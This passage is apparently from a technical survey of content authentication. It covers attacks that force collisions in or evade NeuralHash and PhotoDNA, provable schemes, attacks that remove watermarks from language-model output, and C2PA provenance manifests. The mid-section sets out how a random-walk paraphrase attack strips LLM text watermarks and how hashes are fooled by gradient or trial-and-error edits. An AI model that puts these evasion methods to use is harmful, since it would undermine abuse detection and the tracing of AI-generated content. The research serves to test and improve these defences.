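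Thirteen days after the announcement, a developer using the name Asuhariet Yvgar published a working copy of NeuralHash, rebuilt from code in iOS 14.3. Another user soon produced two dissimilar images with the same hash, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). Apple replied that this was a generic version, not the final one, and that human reviewers and a second, private hash on its servers would check any matches. The blog Educated Guesswork pointed out that the second hash had not been part of the original announcement. The cryptographer Matthew Green expected the final version to have collisions too. Another researcher, Nicholas Weaver, thought that forgers could do little more than annoy Apple's reviewers with garbage images.

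Apple later withdrew the plan, mostly because of criticism over privacy and security. NeuralHash is still on its devices, for a purpose Apple has not disclosed.

### Why tolerance gives an attacker a direction

Unlike SHA-256, NeuralHash lets a forger approach a target hash in small steps, because each of the 96 sums changes gradually as the pixels change. If the sums changed abruptly, ordinary compression would scramble the hash and make it useless for finding copies. Anyone with the network can calculate how each pixel affects each sum, and therefore which small changes bring the hash closer to the target.

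A perceptual hash can withstand compression noise but change under a forger's edits of the same size, because the forger can choose the direction of each edit. Suppose a sum depends equally on all 129,600 pixels. Compression pushes some pixels up and others down, so most of the effects cancel, and the typical total is about $\sqrt{129{,}600}=360$ times the effect of one pixel. A forger can make all the effects add up to 129,600 times the effect of one pixel, which is 360 times the typical total from compression. A neural network is not a plain sum, but Bhatia and Meng's *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash* (2022) found that NeuralHash behaves approximately like one, and used this to build attacks that don't require access to the network's internals.

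A forger can also find the direction by trial. Prokos, Fendley and colleagues, in *Squint Hard Enough*, add faint random patterns $p_1,\dots,p_q$ to a picture $x$, one at a time, and measure how each one changes the distance $D$ to a target hash $h$:

$$g=\frac1q\sum_{j=1}^{q}\big[D(H(x+\lambda p_j),h)-D(H(x),h)\big]\,p_j$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the patterns. The forger adds some of each pattern that reduces the distance and subtracts some of each pattern that increases it. Repeating this moves the picture towards the target. The forger must be able to run the hash but does not need to know how it works or have the target picture.

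### How often the attacks succeeded

Struppek and colleagues attacked NeuralHash with full knowledge of the network. For each of 10,000 photographs, they picked the nearest hash from a stand-in list made from 20,580 dog pictures, then adjusted the photograph until all 96 bits agreed. This succeeded for 90.81% of the photographs, usually leaving only faint patches of colour. Choosing the nearest hash made the task easier than matching one particular picture, but requiring an exact match made it harder.

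Evading a match was even easier. The researchers could change at least one bit of every photograph's hash in about five steps on average, and could flip more than half the bits of every photograph's hash with changes that were hard to see. Even a basic photo editor was often enough to evade a match. Mirroring a picture changed 29% of the bits on average (about 28 of the 96), while moderate JPEG compression changed about 2%. Someone sharing a banned picture could mirror it before uploading, and the recipient could mirror it back.

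PhotoDNA, developed by Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid in 2009, is an older and more widely used hash. It uses no neural network, but divides the picture into a grid and summarises the changes in brightness as 144 numbers, or 1,152 bits. Microsoft keeps the design secret, but a copy of the program leaked in 2021, and Prokos and colleagues used it to test their trial-and-error method on 30 pairs of unlike pictures. They set the match threshold at 1,800, just below the smallest distance they had found between different photographs. Their main run forced a match for 17 pairs, taking about four hours for each, and the best variant of the method had a 90% success rate. They forced a match for all 30 pairs against PDQ, Facebook's 256-bit hash. They also took under an hour to make altered copies that evaded PhotoDNA.

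Later attacks took less time. Zhang and colleagues changed pictures at the scale of the features each hash measures, altering broad patterns for pHash and PDQ and small patches for NeuralHash. On 50 pictures per test, they evaded all four hashes every time. They forced matches every time on pHash, PDQ and PhotoDNA, and in 92% to 98% of attempts on NeuralHash. Most of their PhotoDNA tests used a threshold of 3,855, which makes matches easier to force. At the stricter threshold of 1,800, they still succeeded every time, in half an hour on an ordinary processor, but they changed the pictures about twice as much as Prokos and colleagues had.

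*White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) gives a mathematical description of a function that produced the same outputs as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images. The function is piecewise linear, so an attacker can calculate the direction in which to change an image instead of estimating it. The paper's attacks produce both exact collisions and evasions, with success rates at or near 100%, in seconds or minutes on a laptop. CyberInsider reported that Microsoft had confirmed at least some of the attacks work on the version now in use.

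Deryck and colleagues also found that the hash depends only on the sum of each pixel's red, green and blue values. A forger could therefore turn a red warning light (200, 50, 50) green (50, 200, 50) without any search, and no threshold would catch the change because the hash would stay the same.

### False matches between unaltered photographs

Collisions also happen without an attacker. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran NeuralHash on 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces. An ideal 96-bit hash would need about $2^{48}$ (281 trillion) pictures before two collided. NeuralHash produced its first collision between different-looking faces after about 70,000, and 24 photographs in the set collided with another. After heavy blurring, 588 did. Photographs without people produced no collisions. Similarities between faces make many of the bits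 predictable, and the researchers estimate that for faces the 96 bits are equivalent to about 31 independent bits. They say that Apple reproduced all their results. They call these the first natural exact collisions in NeuralHash, but Bhatia and Meng cite others found in public image collections in 2021.

NeuralHash also gave different hashes to about two-thirds of the duplicates and near-duplicates in the set. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel counted only identical hashes as matches, so allowing a few differing bits would have caught more copies but produced more false matches.

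For PhotoDNA, they measured that trade-off directly, using straight-line distance between hashes. At a threshold of 150, it falsely matched one pair of faces and missed 24.1% of the duplicates. At 175, it missed 17.8% but made 32 false matches. These false matches are rare among the set's roughly 20.5 billion pairs, but a platform that checks each upload against a list of a million faces makes a million comparisons per upload. At the same rates, about one innocent face in 20,000 would match something at the stricter threshold, and one in 640 at the looser one. The first estimate is very rough because it rests on a single false match, and both might differ for other kinds of picture.

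### Secrecy, second hashes and query limits

Secrecy has protected PhotoDNA for most of its history. Prokos and colleagues describe strict agreements that cover the algorithm, the lists of hashes and the results of scans. But an algorithm on millions of phones doesn't stay secret for long. Hiding the list offers only limited protection because, as Educated Guesswork observed, an attacker who has one of the listed pictures and knows the algorithm can compute the target hash.

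This matters more for tracing where a picture came from, because the originals are often public. Singhi, Yadav and colleagues' *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) proposes comparing hashes under encryption, so that even a data leak would not expose them. Its conclusion that collision attacks are impossible seems too strong. Encryption hides the stored hashes, but anyone with the original picture and the hash function can compute the same hash.

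Requiring a match on a second hash protects better against forced matches, at least while the attacker doesn't know that hash. 9to5Mac reported a test in which CLIP, an unrelated image network from OpenAI, did not confuse the colliding NeuralHash images. An attacker who has both hashes can search for a picture that satisfies both, though this should be harder. Requiring two matches also makes evasion easier, since defeating either hash is enough, and it rejects more harmless copies. If each hash independently rejects 5% of them, the pair rejects almost 10%.

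Human review was Apple's last safeguard against forged matches. It suits that task because a reviewer can see at once that the image is not abuse material, but a reviewer checking a photograph for a changed digit would need the original for comparison.

Limiting queries helps when the hash runs only on a server. The method of Prokos and colleagues took up to 20,000 rounds, each with several measurements of the exact distance. It would be impractical against a server that answers only "match" or "no match", a few times a day. Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, dispute the more pessimistic studies. They found PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash considerably robust to attackers without inside knowledge. Their finding is compatible with the others if the attacker has to go through the server, but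 it gives little reassurance once a copy of the algorithm has leaked, as has happened with both PhotoDNA and NeuralHash.

*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest defence, DualShield, which changes how pictures are compared. It adds random noise to both pictures many times and takes the majority verdict. The owner also adds a faint pattern to a picture before publishing it, so that later copies are harder to alter enough to avoid a match. Across eight hashes, DualShield cut the success rate of evasion by attackers with full knowledge from 98.6% to 11.8%, although the rate was still 30.8% for the largest changes tested. Its proven guarantee covers only much smaller changes. DualShield also tolerates harmless edits less well. With one hash, SSCD, the share of harmlessly edited copies that failed to match rose from 0.5% to 23.6%, mainly because of cropping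 and rotation.

Low evasion figures can mislead on their own. With the DualShield defence, a hash called C-PDQ resisted every evasion attempt and recognised every cropped or rotated copy, but it also matched every pair of unrelated pictures in the test, as it had without the defence. DualShield is not designed to stop forced matches.

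## What can be guaranteed when some edits are allowed

Most of the error rates given so far come from tests, and a forger can always try something the testers did not. The proof for Lin and Chang's ordering rule covers only false rejections under JPEG. Information theorists and cryptographers have looked for checks that accept every permitted edit and that no attacker can fool, except with negligible probability. Such checks exist for a few simple kinds of edit.

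### Fixing the permitted edits in advance

Martinian and colleagues consider an author who publishes some content, an editor who changes it, and a reader who sees only the edited version. In their scheme, the designer decides in advance which edits the reader's software will accept, rather than trying to predict what editors will do, because an attacker could exploit any behaviour the designer failed to predict. They describe the acceptable edits with a probability distribution $p(y|x)$, called the reference channel, which gives the chance that permitted editing turns a published symbol $x$ into $y$. Everyone knows this distribution, including attackers. Editors can still make any change, but the software rejects edits that fall outside the reference channel.

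The author publishes $X$, a slightly altered version of the original $S$, and the editor turns $X$ into $Y$. The reader's decoder uses $Y$ and a secret key shared with the author to either produce a reconstruction $\hat S$ of the original or report failure. The encoding distortion $D_e$ is the average difference between $S$ and $X$, and the reconstruction distortion $D_r$ is the average difference between $S$ and $\hat S$.

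A reconstruction is authentic if the editor had no influence on it. Martinian and colleagues write this condition as

$$\hat S \leftrightarrow \{S,X\} \leftrightarrow Y$$

which means that for anyone who knows the original and the published version, the edited version gives no further information about the reconstruction. The author has in effect settled the reconstruction before the editor starts, and the decoder only has to work out what it is. Software that merely tidied up the edited copy would not qualify, because its output would still depend on the editor's changes.

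When a copy passes this check, the reader has recovered a version free of the edits and can compare the two, but the edited copy may still be harmful. If a permitted edit changed a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg, the check would still pass, but the reconstruction would show the original 5 mg.

### An editor who may flip some of the bits

In the simplest case, the content is a long string of random bits, the editor may flip a fraction $p$ of them, and distortion is the fraction of bits that are wrong in the reconstruction. The seven-bit Hamming code shows how authentication can work here. It is a list of 16 strings, called codewords, and every seven-bit string is either a codeword or one flip away from exactly one codeword. Suppose the original is 1011011 and the editor may flip one bit in seven. The author publishes the nearest codeword, 1011010. The editor flips the second bit, which gives 1111010,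 and the decoder moves back to the nearest codeword, 1011010. The reconstruction differs from the original only in the last bit, which the author changed, so the distortion is one bit in seven.

If the editor also flips the fifth bit, the nearest codeword becomes 1111111, which the author never published. To catch this, the author and reader share a secret key. The full list of codewords is public, but the key marks a random fraction $2^{-n\gamma}$ of them as admissible, where $n$ is the length of the content. The author publishes only admissible codewords, and the decoder rejects all others. An attacker who pushes the content towards a different codeword has to guess which ones are admissible, and succeeds with probability $2^{-n\gamma}$. With $n=10{,}000$ and $\gamma=1/\sqrt n$, that is $2^{-100}$. Having fewer admissible codewords forces the author to change the content slightly more to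 reach one, but the extra distortion per bit vanishes as the content gets longer.

For long content, the author can therefore achieve $(D_e,D_r)=(p,p)$. The reader then recovers a version as accurate as the published one, despite the edits.

No scheme can make $D_r$ smaller than $p$. Let $h(q)=-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$. A reconstruction that is wrong in a fraction $D$ of the bits must carry at least $1-h(D)$ bits of information about each original bit. A channel that flips a fraction $p$ of the bits can deliver at most $1-h(p)$, so $D\ge p$. For example, if the editor may flip 10% of the bits, the channel can deliver at most about 0.53 bits of information per bit sent, which is just enough for a reconstruction with 10% errors.

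At the point $(1/2,p)$, the author compresses the original, signs the result and protects it with an error-correcting code. The reader's reconstruction is no better than before, and an editor could not make sense of the published version, which now differs from the original in half its bits, as an unrelated string would.

At the other extreme, $(0,1/2)$, the author publishes the original unaltered. The decoder then has nothing to authenticate, so a reader who does not rely on the edited copy can only guess and gets half the bits wrong. A reader who did not need authentication could trust the edited copy and have only a fraction $p$ of the bits wrong. To provide the same accuracy with authentication, the author must alter a fraction $p$ of the bits before publishing. An author who finds this too much can protect only part of the content. If $p$ is 10% and half the content is protected, the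 encoding distortion falls from 10% to 5%, but the reconstruction distortion rises from 10% to 30%.

When $p=0$, the point $(p,p)$ becomes $(0,0)$, which corresponds to the guarantee an ordinary signature gives. The author alters nothing, and the reader either recovers the original exactly or learns that someone has changed it.

For other kinds of content and editing, Martinian and colleagues prove that a pair of distortions is achievable exactly when the author can find a description $U$ of the original that meets both distortion limits and satisfies

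$$I(U;Y)\ge I(U;S)$$

where $I$ measures how much information one quantity gives about another. Roughly, the edited copy must give at least as much information about the description as the original does. The theorem assumes very long content whose symbols are statistically independent, so it gives limits to aim for and not the error rate of a finished product.

Two extensions make the scheme more practical. In one, the author digitally signs the reconstruction and hides the signature in the content, so anyone can check the reconstruction without a secret key. The other uses several nested reference channels, so the reader gets a fine reconstruction after mild edits and a coarse one after harsher edits.

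Martinian and colleagues suggest scanned text as one use, with misread characters as the benign changes. But the author also has to alter the text before publication, which can change its meaning. "Give 5 mg daily" is 120 bits long, so tolerating flips in 1% of them means altering about one bit, and a single bit separates a 5 from a 4. This trade-off arises because the protection has to be embedded in the content. A hospital that can send a signed copy of the order alongside the edited one does not have to alter anything.

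### The cost of using a watermark instead

Martinian and colleagues also calculate how well a robust watermark could do if it held a signed, compressed copy of the content. This design wastes capacity because the content already resembles the copy embedded in it. If the editor may flip 1% of the bits, the best possible scheme lets the author alter only 1% of the bits and leaves only 1% wrong in the reader's reconstruction. By their formulas, an author who alters 1% of the bits under the watermark design leaves about 38% wrong in the reconstruction. The two distortions can be made equal only at about 12% each. The loss is greatest when the permitted edits are mildest, which is where designers usually want to work.

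The other design embeds a fragile watermark, uses the damage to estimate how severe the editing was, and accepts the content if the severity is below a threshold. This is insecure if the measure of severity is wrong, because an attacker can look for an edit that matters to people but scores low. In the reference-channel scheme, a badly chosen measure makes the distortions larger than necessary but does not help a forger, because the decoder does not use it to decide what to accept. Martinian and colleagues expect some mismatch in any practical measure, since accurate models of meaning are complex and hard to learn.

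### Hashes that preserve a distance

Sometimes the verifier has only a short digest of the original. Perceptual hashes are meant for this, but attackers who know the hash function can make it give the wrong answer. A property-preserving hash comes with a proof that they cannot. It consists of a function $h$ that compresses its input and a procedure Eval that takes two digests and answers a yes-or-no question $P$ about the inputs, such as whether they differ in at least $t$ bits. Fleischhacker, Larsen and Simkin (2021), in *Property-Preserving Hash Functions from Standard Assumptions*, use the strongest of several definitions. The designer picks $h$ at random from a family and gives it to the attacker, who then chooses $x_0$ and $x_1$. For every attacker with realistic computing power,

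$$\Pr\big[\text{Eval}(h(x_0),h(x_1))\neq P(x_0,x_1)\big]\le \text{negl}(\lambda)$$

where $\lambda$ is the security parameter and negl is a function that shrinks faster than any power of $1/\lambda$. The bound covers both collisions and evasion, and it holds against attackers with the kind of knowledge that broke NeuralHash.

Their construction handles the Hamming distance, the number of bits where two strings differ. It first turns each string into a set, using the number $2i-x_i$ for bit $i$. The string 1011 becomes {1, 4, 5, 7} and 1001 becomes {1, 4, 6, 7}. Each differing bit produces two numbers that each appear in only one set, here 5 and 6.

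The digest is a table with several rows. Each number has its own random vector, and the hash adds that vector to one cell in every row, using a random function for each row to choose the cell. To compare two digests, the verifier subtracts one table from the other, which cancels the numbers the sets share and leaves only the differences. The verifier then finds a cell that holds a single vector, identifies its number, removes that vector from every row, and repeats. If the table empties, the verifier counts the numbers it has removed. If the table is not empty but no cell holds a single vector, there were too many differences.

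Fleischhacker and colleagues show that, for almost every choice of the random functions, an attacker cannot find inputs with few differences that make the process get stuck, because none exist. There may be several vectors whose sum looks like a single one, but an attacker who found them would have solved the short integer solution problem, a well-studied lattice problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

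The digest takes about $t\lambda^2\log_2(2\ell)$ bits for an input of $\ell$ bits. With $\lambda=128$ and a tolerance of $t=100$ bits, the digest of a one-megabyte photograph would be roughly 5 megabytes, larger than the photograph itself. Other constructions need only about $t\log_2\ell$ bits, but no construction can use much less. Fleischhacker and colleagues prove that the digest must have at least on the order of $t\log(\min\{\ell/t,1/\delta\})$ bits, where $\delta$ is the error probability. In their proof, one person encodes a list of numbers as a string and sends only its digest. The other can recover any number on the list by hashing test strings and using the digests to check which are close to the original string, so the digest must be large enough to hold the list.

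Holmgren and colleagues later gave a bound with no hidden constants. A digest that can tell whether two $n$-bit strings differ in at most $t$ bits needs at least $\log_2\binom{n}{t}$ bits. For a million-bit picture, a 96-bit digest, the length of NeuralHash, could tolerate at most five changed bits. Short perceptual hashes avoid the bound only because they sometimes give wrong answers.

Counting bits is also a poor way to compare photographs, since a slight change of brightness can alter every pixel. Asghar, Zhang and Kaafar (2025), in *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates*, built the first property-preserving hash that takes the size of each change into account. It adds up all the increases in pixel values and, separately, all the decreases, and asks whether both totals are below their limits. If three pixels go from (100, 120, 90) to (103, 118, 90), the totals are 3 and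 2. The digest is a polynomial,

$$h(\mathbf x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-a_i z)^{x_i} \bmod z^{t+1}$$

where $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$, the $a_i$ are distinct random numbers, and arithmetic on the coefficients is modulo a prime slightly larger than $n$. Dividing one picture's polynomial by another's cancels whatever they have in common. If the totals are within their limits, a version of Euclid's algorithm recovers them from what is left.

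Two pictures within the limits are guaranteed to match, so nobody can evade the hash without exceeding them. Pictures outside the limits are not guaranteed to differ. Asghar and colleagues estimate that accidental matches between such pictures are extremely rare, but they have no proof that an attacker cannot construct one. A verifier checking whether a picture is authentic most needs this missing guarantee.

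Their tests on 9,459 photographs also show that harmless versions of a picture can be far apart. To avoid any match between different photographs, they had to keep each total below about 0.4% of its maximum. Dimming a photograph to 75% of its brightness moved it 2.3% on average, although a standard measure of visible difference barely changed. A limit of about 2.6% would accept most of the dimmed copies but could also match up to 2% of all pairs of photographs, or almost 900,000 pairs. Even at the 0.4% limit, their formula gives a digest of 5.6 million bits for a picture of 1.2 million bits.

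### A limit on every threshold

The dimmed photographs are an example of a general problem. Let $d$ be any distance, $x$ the original, $b$ a benign edit of it and $m$ a harmful one, and suppose that the benign edit is at least as far from the original, so $d(x,b)\ge d(x,m)$. A threshold check accepts a text $y$ if $d(x,y)\le\tau$. If it accepts $b$, then

$$d(x,m)\le d(x,b)\le\tau$$

and it accepts $m$ too. Every threshold therefore either rejects the benign edit or accepts the harmful one. Choosing a separate threshold for each original does not help, since the argument concerns a single $x$. A property-preserving hash does not help either, because it only guarantees that the verifier measures $d$ correctly.

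In text, it is easy to find harmless edits that change more than harmful ones. Writing "Give 5 mg daily" in capitals flips ten bits, while changing the 5 to a 4 flips one. Counting inserted, deleted and replaced characters gives the same result. Adding a zero to make the dose ten times larger takes one insertion, while rewording the instruction as "The daily dose is 5 mg" takes at least seven edits because it is seven characters longer.

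The argument does not apply to a check that uses more than a single distance. For example, a check could require every number to stay the same and apply a distance threshold only to the remaining words. It would reject the tenfold dose however close it was to the original. As with any invariant, though, a forger could look for a harmful change that leaves the numbers the same.

The other option is to use a different distance. A neural network can turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the verifier can measure the distance between the lists. The argument does not rule this out, and a threshold would work perfectly if the network placed every benign edit closer to the original than every harmful one. But the method would then depend entirely on the network to separate benign edits from tampering, and the designer would need evidence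 that it does so for edits chosen by an attacker. Average accuracy on ordinary paraphrases is not enough, since a forger needs only one harmful edit that the network places too close to the original. NeuralHash also measured a learned distance, and attackers used the network itself to find its mistakes.

A designer could apply a property-preserving hash to the network's output. This would prevent an attacker from exploiting the comparison of digests, but the attacker could still exploit the conversion of text to numbers, which the proof does not cover.

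In some cases, no measure of distance between texts can distinguish a benign edit from tampering, however well the network is trained. An authorized change of dose and a forged one can produce the same text. And if a nurse and a lawyer disagree about whether a rewording is acceptable, no single threshold can satisfy both.

### Whether a watermark can survive every acceptable edit

A watermark that identifies the source has to survive benign edits, ideally all of them. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without making the output significantly worse. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes. Zhang and colleagues prove that strong watermarks are impossible under certain assumptions, even if the attacker does not know the key or which scheme is in use.

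They begin by noting that a cheating student can use any unmarked essay that would get the same grade, even if it isn't a paraphrase of the watermarked one. The attacker therefore makes a small random change to the output, keeps the change if the result is at least as good as the original, and repeats this many times. The proof depends on three assumptions.

**The attacker must be able to judge quality**, using a score $Q(x,y)$ for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Zhang and colleagues argue that checking an answer is usually no harder than producing one, so the attacker could even use the watermarked model to do the scoring.

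**Small changes can lead anywhere.** Each random change must have a reasonable chance of preserving quality. The attacker must also be able to get from any good response to any other through a series of good responses, and in a practical number of steps. After enough steps, the current response is then almost independent of the starting point. The number of steps needed for this is the mixing time, which satisfies

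$$t_{\text{mix}}(\epsilon)\le O\!\left(\frac{1}{1-g}\,\log\frac{1}{\pi_{\min}\,\epsilon}\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is how far from independence the attacker will tolerate, $\pi_{\min}$ is the long-run probability of the least likely response, and $g$ is the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the matrix of step probabilities. With $N$ equally likely essays the logarithm contains $\log N$, which grows only in proportion to an essay's length. The danger for the attacker is that $g$ may be very close to 1, which happens when the good responses form clusters with few paths between them.

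**By definition, a useful watermark's detector rarely flags unmarked text.** For any fixed response, the chance that a randomly chosen key makes the detector flag it must be at most some small $\epsilon_{\text{pos}}$.

Once the walk has mixed, the final response is almost independent of the original one, and therefore of the key, so the detector flags it with probability at most about $\epsilon_{\text{pos}}+\epsilon$. For example, if the detector wrongly flags 1% of unmarked essays, it will flag the attacker's essay only slightly more than 1% of the time.

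Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three text watermarks with Llama 2, a small open model. They used a weaker language model to replace a few words at a time, and judged quality with GPT-3.5 and other scoring models. Before the attack, the detectors' average scores were 3.5 to 8.2 standard deviations above unmarked text. Afterwards they were 0.7 to 1.6, below the usual cut-off of 1.645. GPT-4, which was not used in the attack, rated the texts that had lost their watermark slightly below the originals, with average scores between −0.07 and −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1.

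The second assumption fails for a mathematics problem with one correct answer, since every change makes the answer worse. The Kempner Institute's *Watermarking in the Sand*, a plain-language account of the result, replies that such an answer has no room for a watermark either. But this reply doesn't cover a prompt that might have many good answers that are far apart, like the codewords of the Hamming code. A scheme could mark some of those answers, and an attacker making small changes would never get from one to another.

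The theorem matters less for detecting tampering than for identifying a source. An attacker who removes a mark prevents the verifier from confirming where the text came from, but has not made altered text pass as genuine. The attack can also change the meaning, because it aims only for equal quality. An attacker who needed to preserve the meaning could score faithfulness instead of quality, and the proof would still apply if its assumptions held. Those assumptions are less likely to hold for a dosage order than for an essay, because a dosage order has few faithful rewordings.

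### Testing the assumptions

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested whether the assumptions hold in practice. There are far too many possible texts to compute $g$, so they instead took two responses to the same prompt, ran the attack on one of them for 100 to 1,000 steps, and asked a language model which of the two the result came from. If the walk had mixed, the model could only have guessed. In 4,555 tests, Llama 3.1 identified the right starting text 98.8% of the time, and stronger models got the remaining cases right.

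This is good evidence that the walks had not mixed, so the theorem does not apply to attacks of that length. It is weaker evidence that watermarks survive, because a story can keep its plot and characters while losing the pattern of word choices that the detector measures. Their own results include many such cases.

They also doubt that an attacker can always get from one good response to another by small edits. Turning the plot of *Star Wars* into that of *The Lord of the Rings* this way would probably produce some muddled stories in between, which a strict judge would reject. An attacker could allow brief drops in quality or make larger edits, but the proof would then need different assumptions.

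Judging quality was also difficult. The best automated judge, a specially trained version of GPT-4o, had an F1 score of 77.4% on 795 edits that people had rated. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one measure. This judge was too expensive for long attacks, so Harel-Canada and colleagues used a cheaper one that scored 69.8%. Mistakes accumulate over hundreds of steps because each wrongly accepted edit becomes the starting point for the next edit.

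With this judge, they ran seven versions of the attack against three watermarks, changing anything from single words to whole documents. The attacks removed the mark 26.1% of the time on average. Human reviewers found that most of the successful attacks had made the text worse, which reduced the average to 10.5%. But an attacker would choose the version that works best, not an average one:

| Watermark | Most effective edits | Mark removed | Mark removed and quality kept |
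|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | short spans of words | 32.4% | 22.7% |
| SIR | single sentences | 74.7% | 48.6% |
| Adaptive | whole documents | 45.2% | 18.1% |

The last column is a rough estimate because it is based on at most 20 texts per row, reviewed by ten volunteers. Even so, a watermark that an attacker can remove almost half the time without lowering quality is not strong in Zhang and colleagues' sense.

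The obstacles may also shrink as models improve. Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that cheap reasoning models could make judges accurate enough for the attack to work, and the judges they used date from 2025 or earlier. Zhang and colleagues expected their assumptions to become easier to satisfy over time. In their thought experiment, the attacker adds an arbitrary mathematical condition to the prompt, strict enough that only one good response is likely to meet it. A model able to find that response would have no room to hide a watermark. The models of 2023 could not follow such instructions. An attacker who has an equally capable model without a watermark can skip the attack and use that model instead.

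## Signed edit histories and proofs of permitted edits

A doctor and a forger can make the same edit to a dose, so a verifier sometimes needs to know who made it. The main industry standard for recording this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations. C2PA calls its provenance records Content Credentials, and cameras, photo editors and AI image generators can attach them to files. Android users have been able to open them in Google's Messages app since September 2026. Sood (2026) notes in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* that the app shows a file's history but doesn't tell the user whether the content is real.

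### What a manifest contains

C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026) is version 2.3 of the specification, and version 2.4 has since followed. A tool that creates or edits a file attaches a manifest to it. The manifest contains assertions, which are labelled statements about the file, such as the camera model or the edits made, and a claim, which lists the assertions with a hash of each. The tool signs the claim, so any later change to an assertion can be detected.

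Certificate issuers on C2PA's trust list certify hardware and software, not the people using them. A validator (a program that checks manifests) trusts a signature if its certificate traces back to that list. A signature may therefore show which camera app a picture came from, but not who took it.

One assertion must be an exact hash of the file, which C2PA calls the hard binding. The hash skips the bytes that the manifest itself occupies, since a manifest cannot contain its own hash. Another assertion lists the actions performed on the file and must include either "created" or "opened". For a created file, this assertion also gives the type of source, such as a camera or a generative model. The manifest links to any source files, called ingredients, and gives the role of each. An ingredient can be the parent file that someone opened and edited, a component such as a clip in a longer video,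 or an input such as a prompt for an image generator.

Version 2.3 extends this to plain text by encoding the manifest as a run of invisible Unicode characters. Such a manifest is fragile. For example, Feng and colleagues' normaliser deletes invisible characters, so it would probably delete the manifest.

### From camera to crop to recompression

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of twenty protesters in a large, otherwise empty square. The camera writes a manifest with its model, the time, a thumbnail and a hash of the image, and signs it. A validator recomputes the hash and confirms that a trusted camera product signed this exact file.

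A newspaper's picture editor then crops the photograph until the protesters fill the frame, so the camera's hash no longer matches. If the editing program supports C2PA, it validates the camera's manifest when it opens the picture and records the result. When it exports the crop, it writes a new manifest containing a hash of the new file, an "opened" action that links to the original as the parent, and a "cropped" action. It signs this manifest with its own key and stores the camera's manifest next to it.

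A reader's validator can check both signatures and the new hash, but not the camera's hash without the original file. The reader has to rely on the program's record that the original was valid when someone opened it, as C2PA explains in its introduction to the standard.

Finally, a social network recompresses the picture, which breaks the new hash even though nobody would notice the difference. What the reader sees then depends on how the platform handled the manifest:

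| Version of the picture | What the validator finds | What the reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Camera file | Hash matches, camera's signature trusted | A camera product signed this exact file |
| Crop from a C2PA editor | Hash matches, editor's signature trusted | The editor recorded a crop of a signed photograph |
| Recompressed, platform adds a manifest | Hash matches, platform's signature trusted | The platform recorded a conversion after the crop |
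| Recompressed, old manifest left in place | Hash does not match | Something changed after the crop |
| Recompressed, manifest stripped | No manifest | Nothing, unless a search finds a stored copy |

If the platform leaves the old manifest in place, the verifier falsely rejects the file. C2PA avoids false rejections only when every tool that changes the file also signs a new record.

### Who decides whether an edit is acceptable

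The C2PA specification defines an editorial transformation as one that alters the intent or meaning of the content, and gives re-encoding and scaling as examples of non-editorial ones. A validator checks that the provenance data belongs to the file, has the correct form and has not changed since signing. It doesn't test whether an edit was editorial, and C2PA's guiding principles rule out any judgment on whether provenance data is "good" or "bad", so readers must decide for themselves whether the newspaper's crop was benign.

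The reader has to rely on the tool's description, which can be vague. For edits without a specific label, C2PA's guidance for developers suggests the general label "edited" with a note such as "Paintbrush tool". That entry could describe removing a speck of dust or painting out a protester. The list of actions may also be incomplete. Version 2.3 recommends, but does not require, that tools state whether they have listed every action. It also lets tools include "gathered" actions, which C2PA does not attribute to the signer.

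A signed edit history can omit some edits. If someone crops a picture in a program that doesn't support C2PA and then opens it in one that does, the signer of the next manifest implicitly vouches for the crop under the standard's rules.

A newspaper could write a stricter rule, such as accepting only pictures whose listed actions are crops and proportional resizes. Version 2.3 makes this easier because it gives proportional resizing its own label. But the newspaper would still accept a picture with a protester painted out if a dishonest program with a trusted certificate recorded that edit as a resize.

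### Redacting details and recovering lost manifests

A detailed edit history can put people at risk. Masnick (2026) retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS, in which a documentary maker wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously. Her production software supports C2PA and asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it, so the footage might reveal who she is.

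C2PA therefore lets a later tool redact an assertion, such as a location, from an earlier manifest. The signed claim still contains the assertion's hash, so the earlier signature remains valid. The new manifest records what kind of assertion the tool removed. Tools may not redact the list of actions or the hash of the file, so a tool that follows the rules can remove a photograph's location but not the record that it was cropped.

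A hash can reveal a short assertion, such as a street name, because anyone can hash every street name in a city until one matches. To prevent this, the specification lets tools add 16 or 32 random bytes to each assertion before hashing it.

Anyone can also delete the whole manifest, and many platforms do so routinely. A publisher can prepare for this by storing a copy of the manifest in an online repository and adding a soft binding, which is an invisible watermark or a fingerprint such as a perceptual hash. A reader who finds the picture without its manifest can use the soft binding to look up the stored copy. A forger could transfer the watermark to a different picture, so C2PA suggests comparing fingerprints as well. If the only match is a fingerprint, it recommends that a person check the result by eye.

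A search by soft binding can also expose a substituted manifest. In an example from C2PA's guidance, a man strips the manifest from an old video of civil unrest and re-signs it as recent footage. A news producer runs the search, finds the original manifest with its earlier time stamp, and rejects the story.

A recovered manifest can't verify a recompressed copy exactly, because its hash was computed from the file before recompression. It shows only that the copy resembles a signed picture. C2PA forbids replacing the exact hash with a soft binding, such as a perceptual hash, because attackers can make different images produce matching perceptual hashes.

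### Valid credentials on generated pictures

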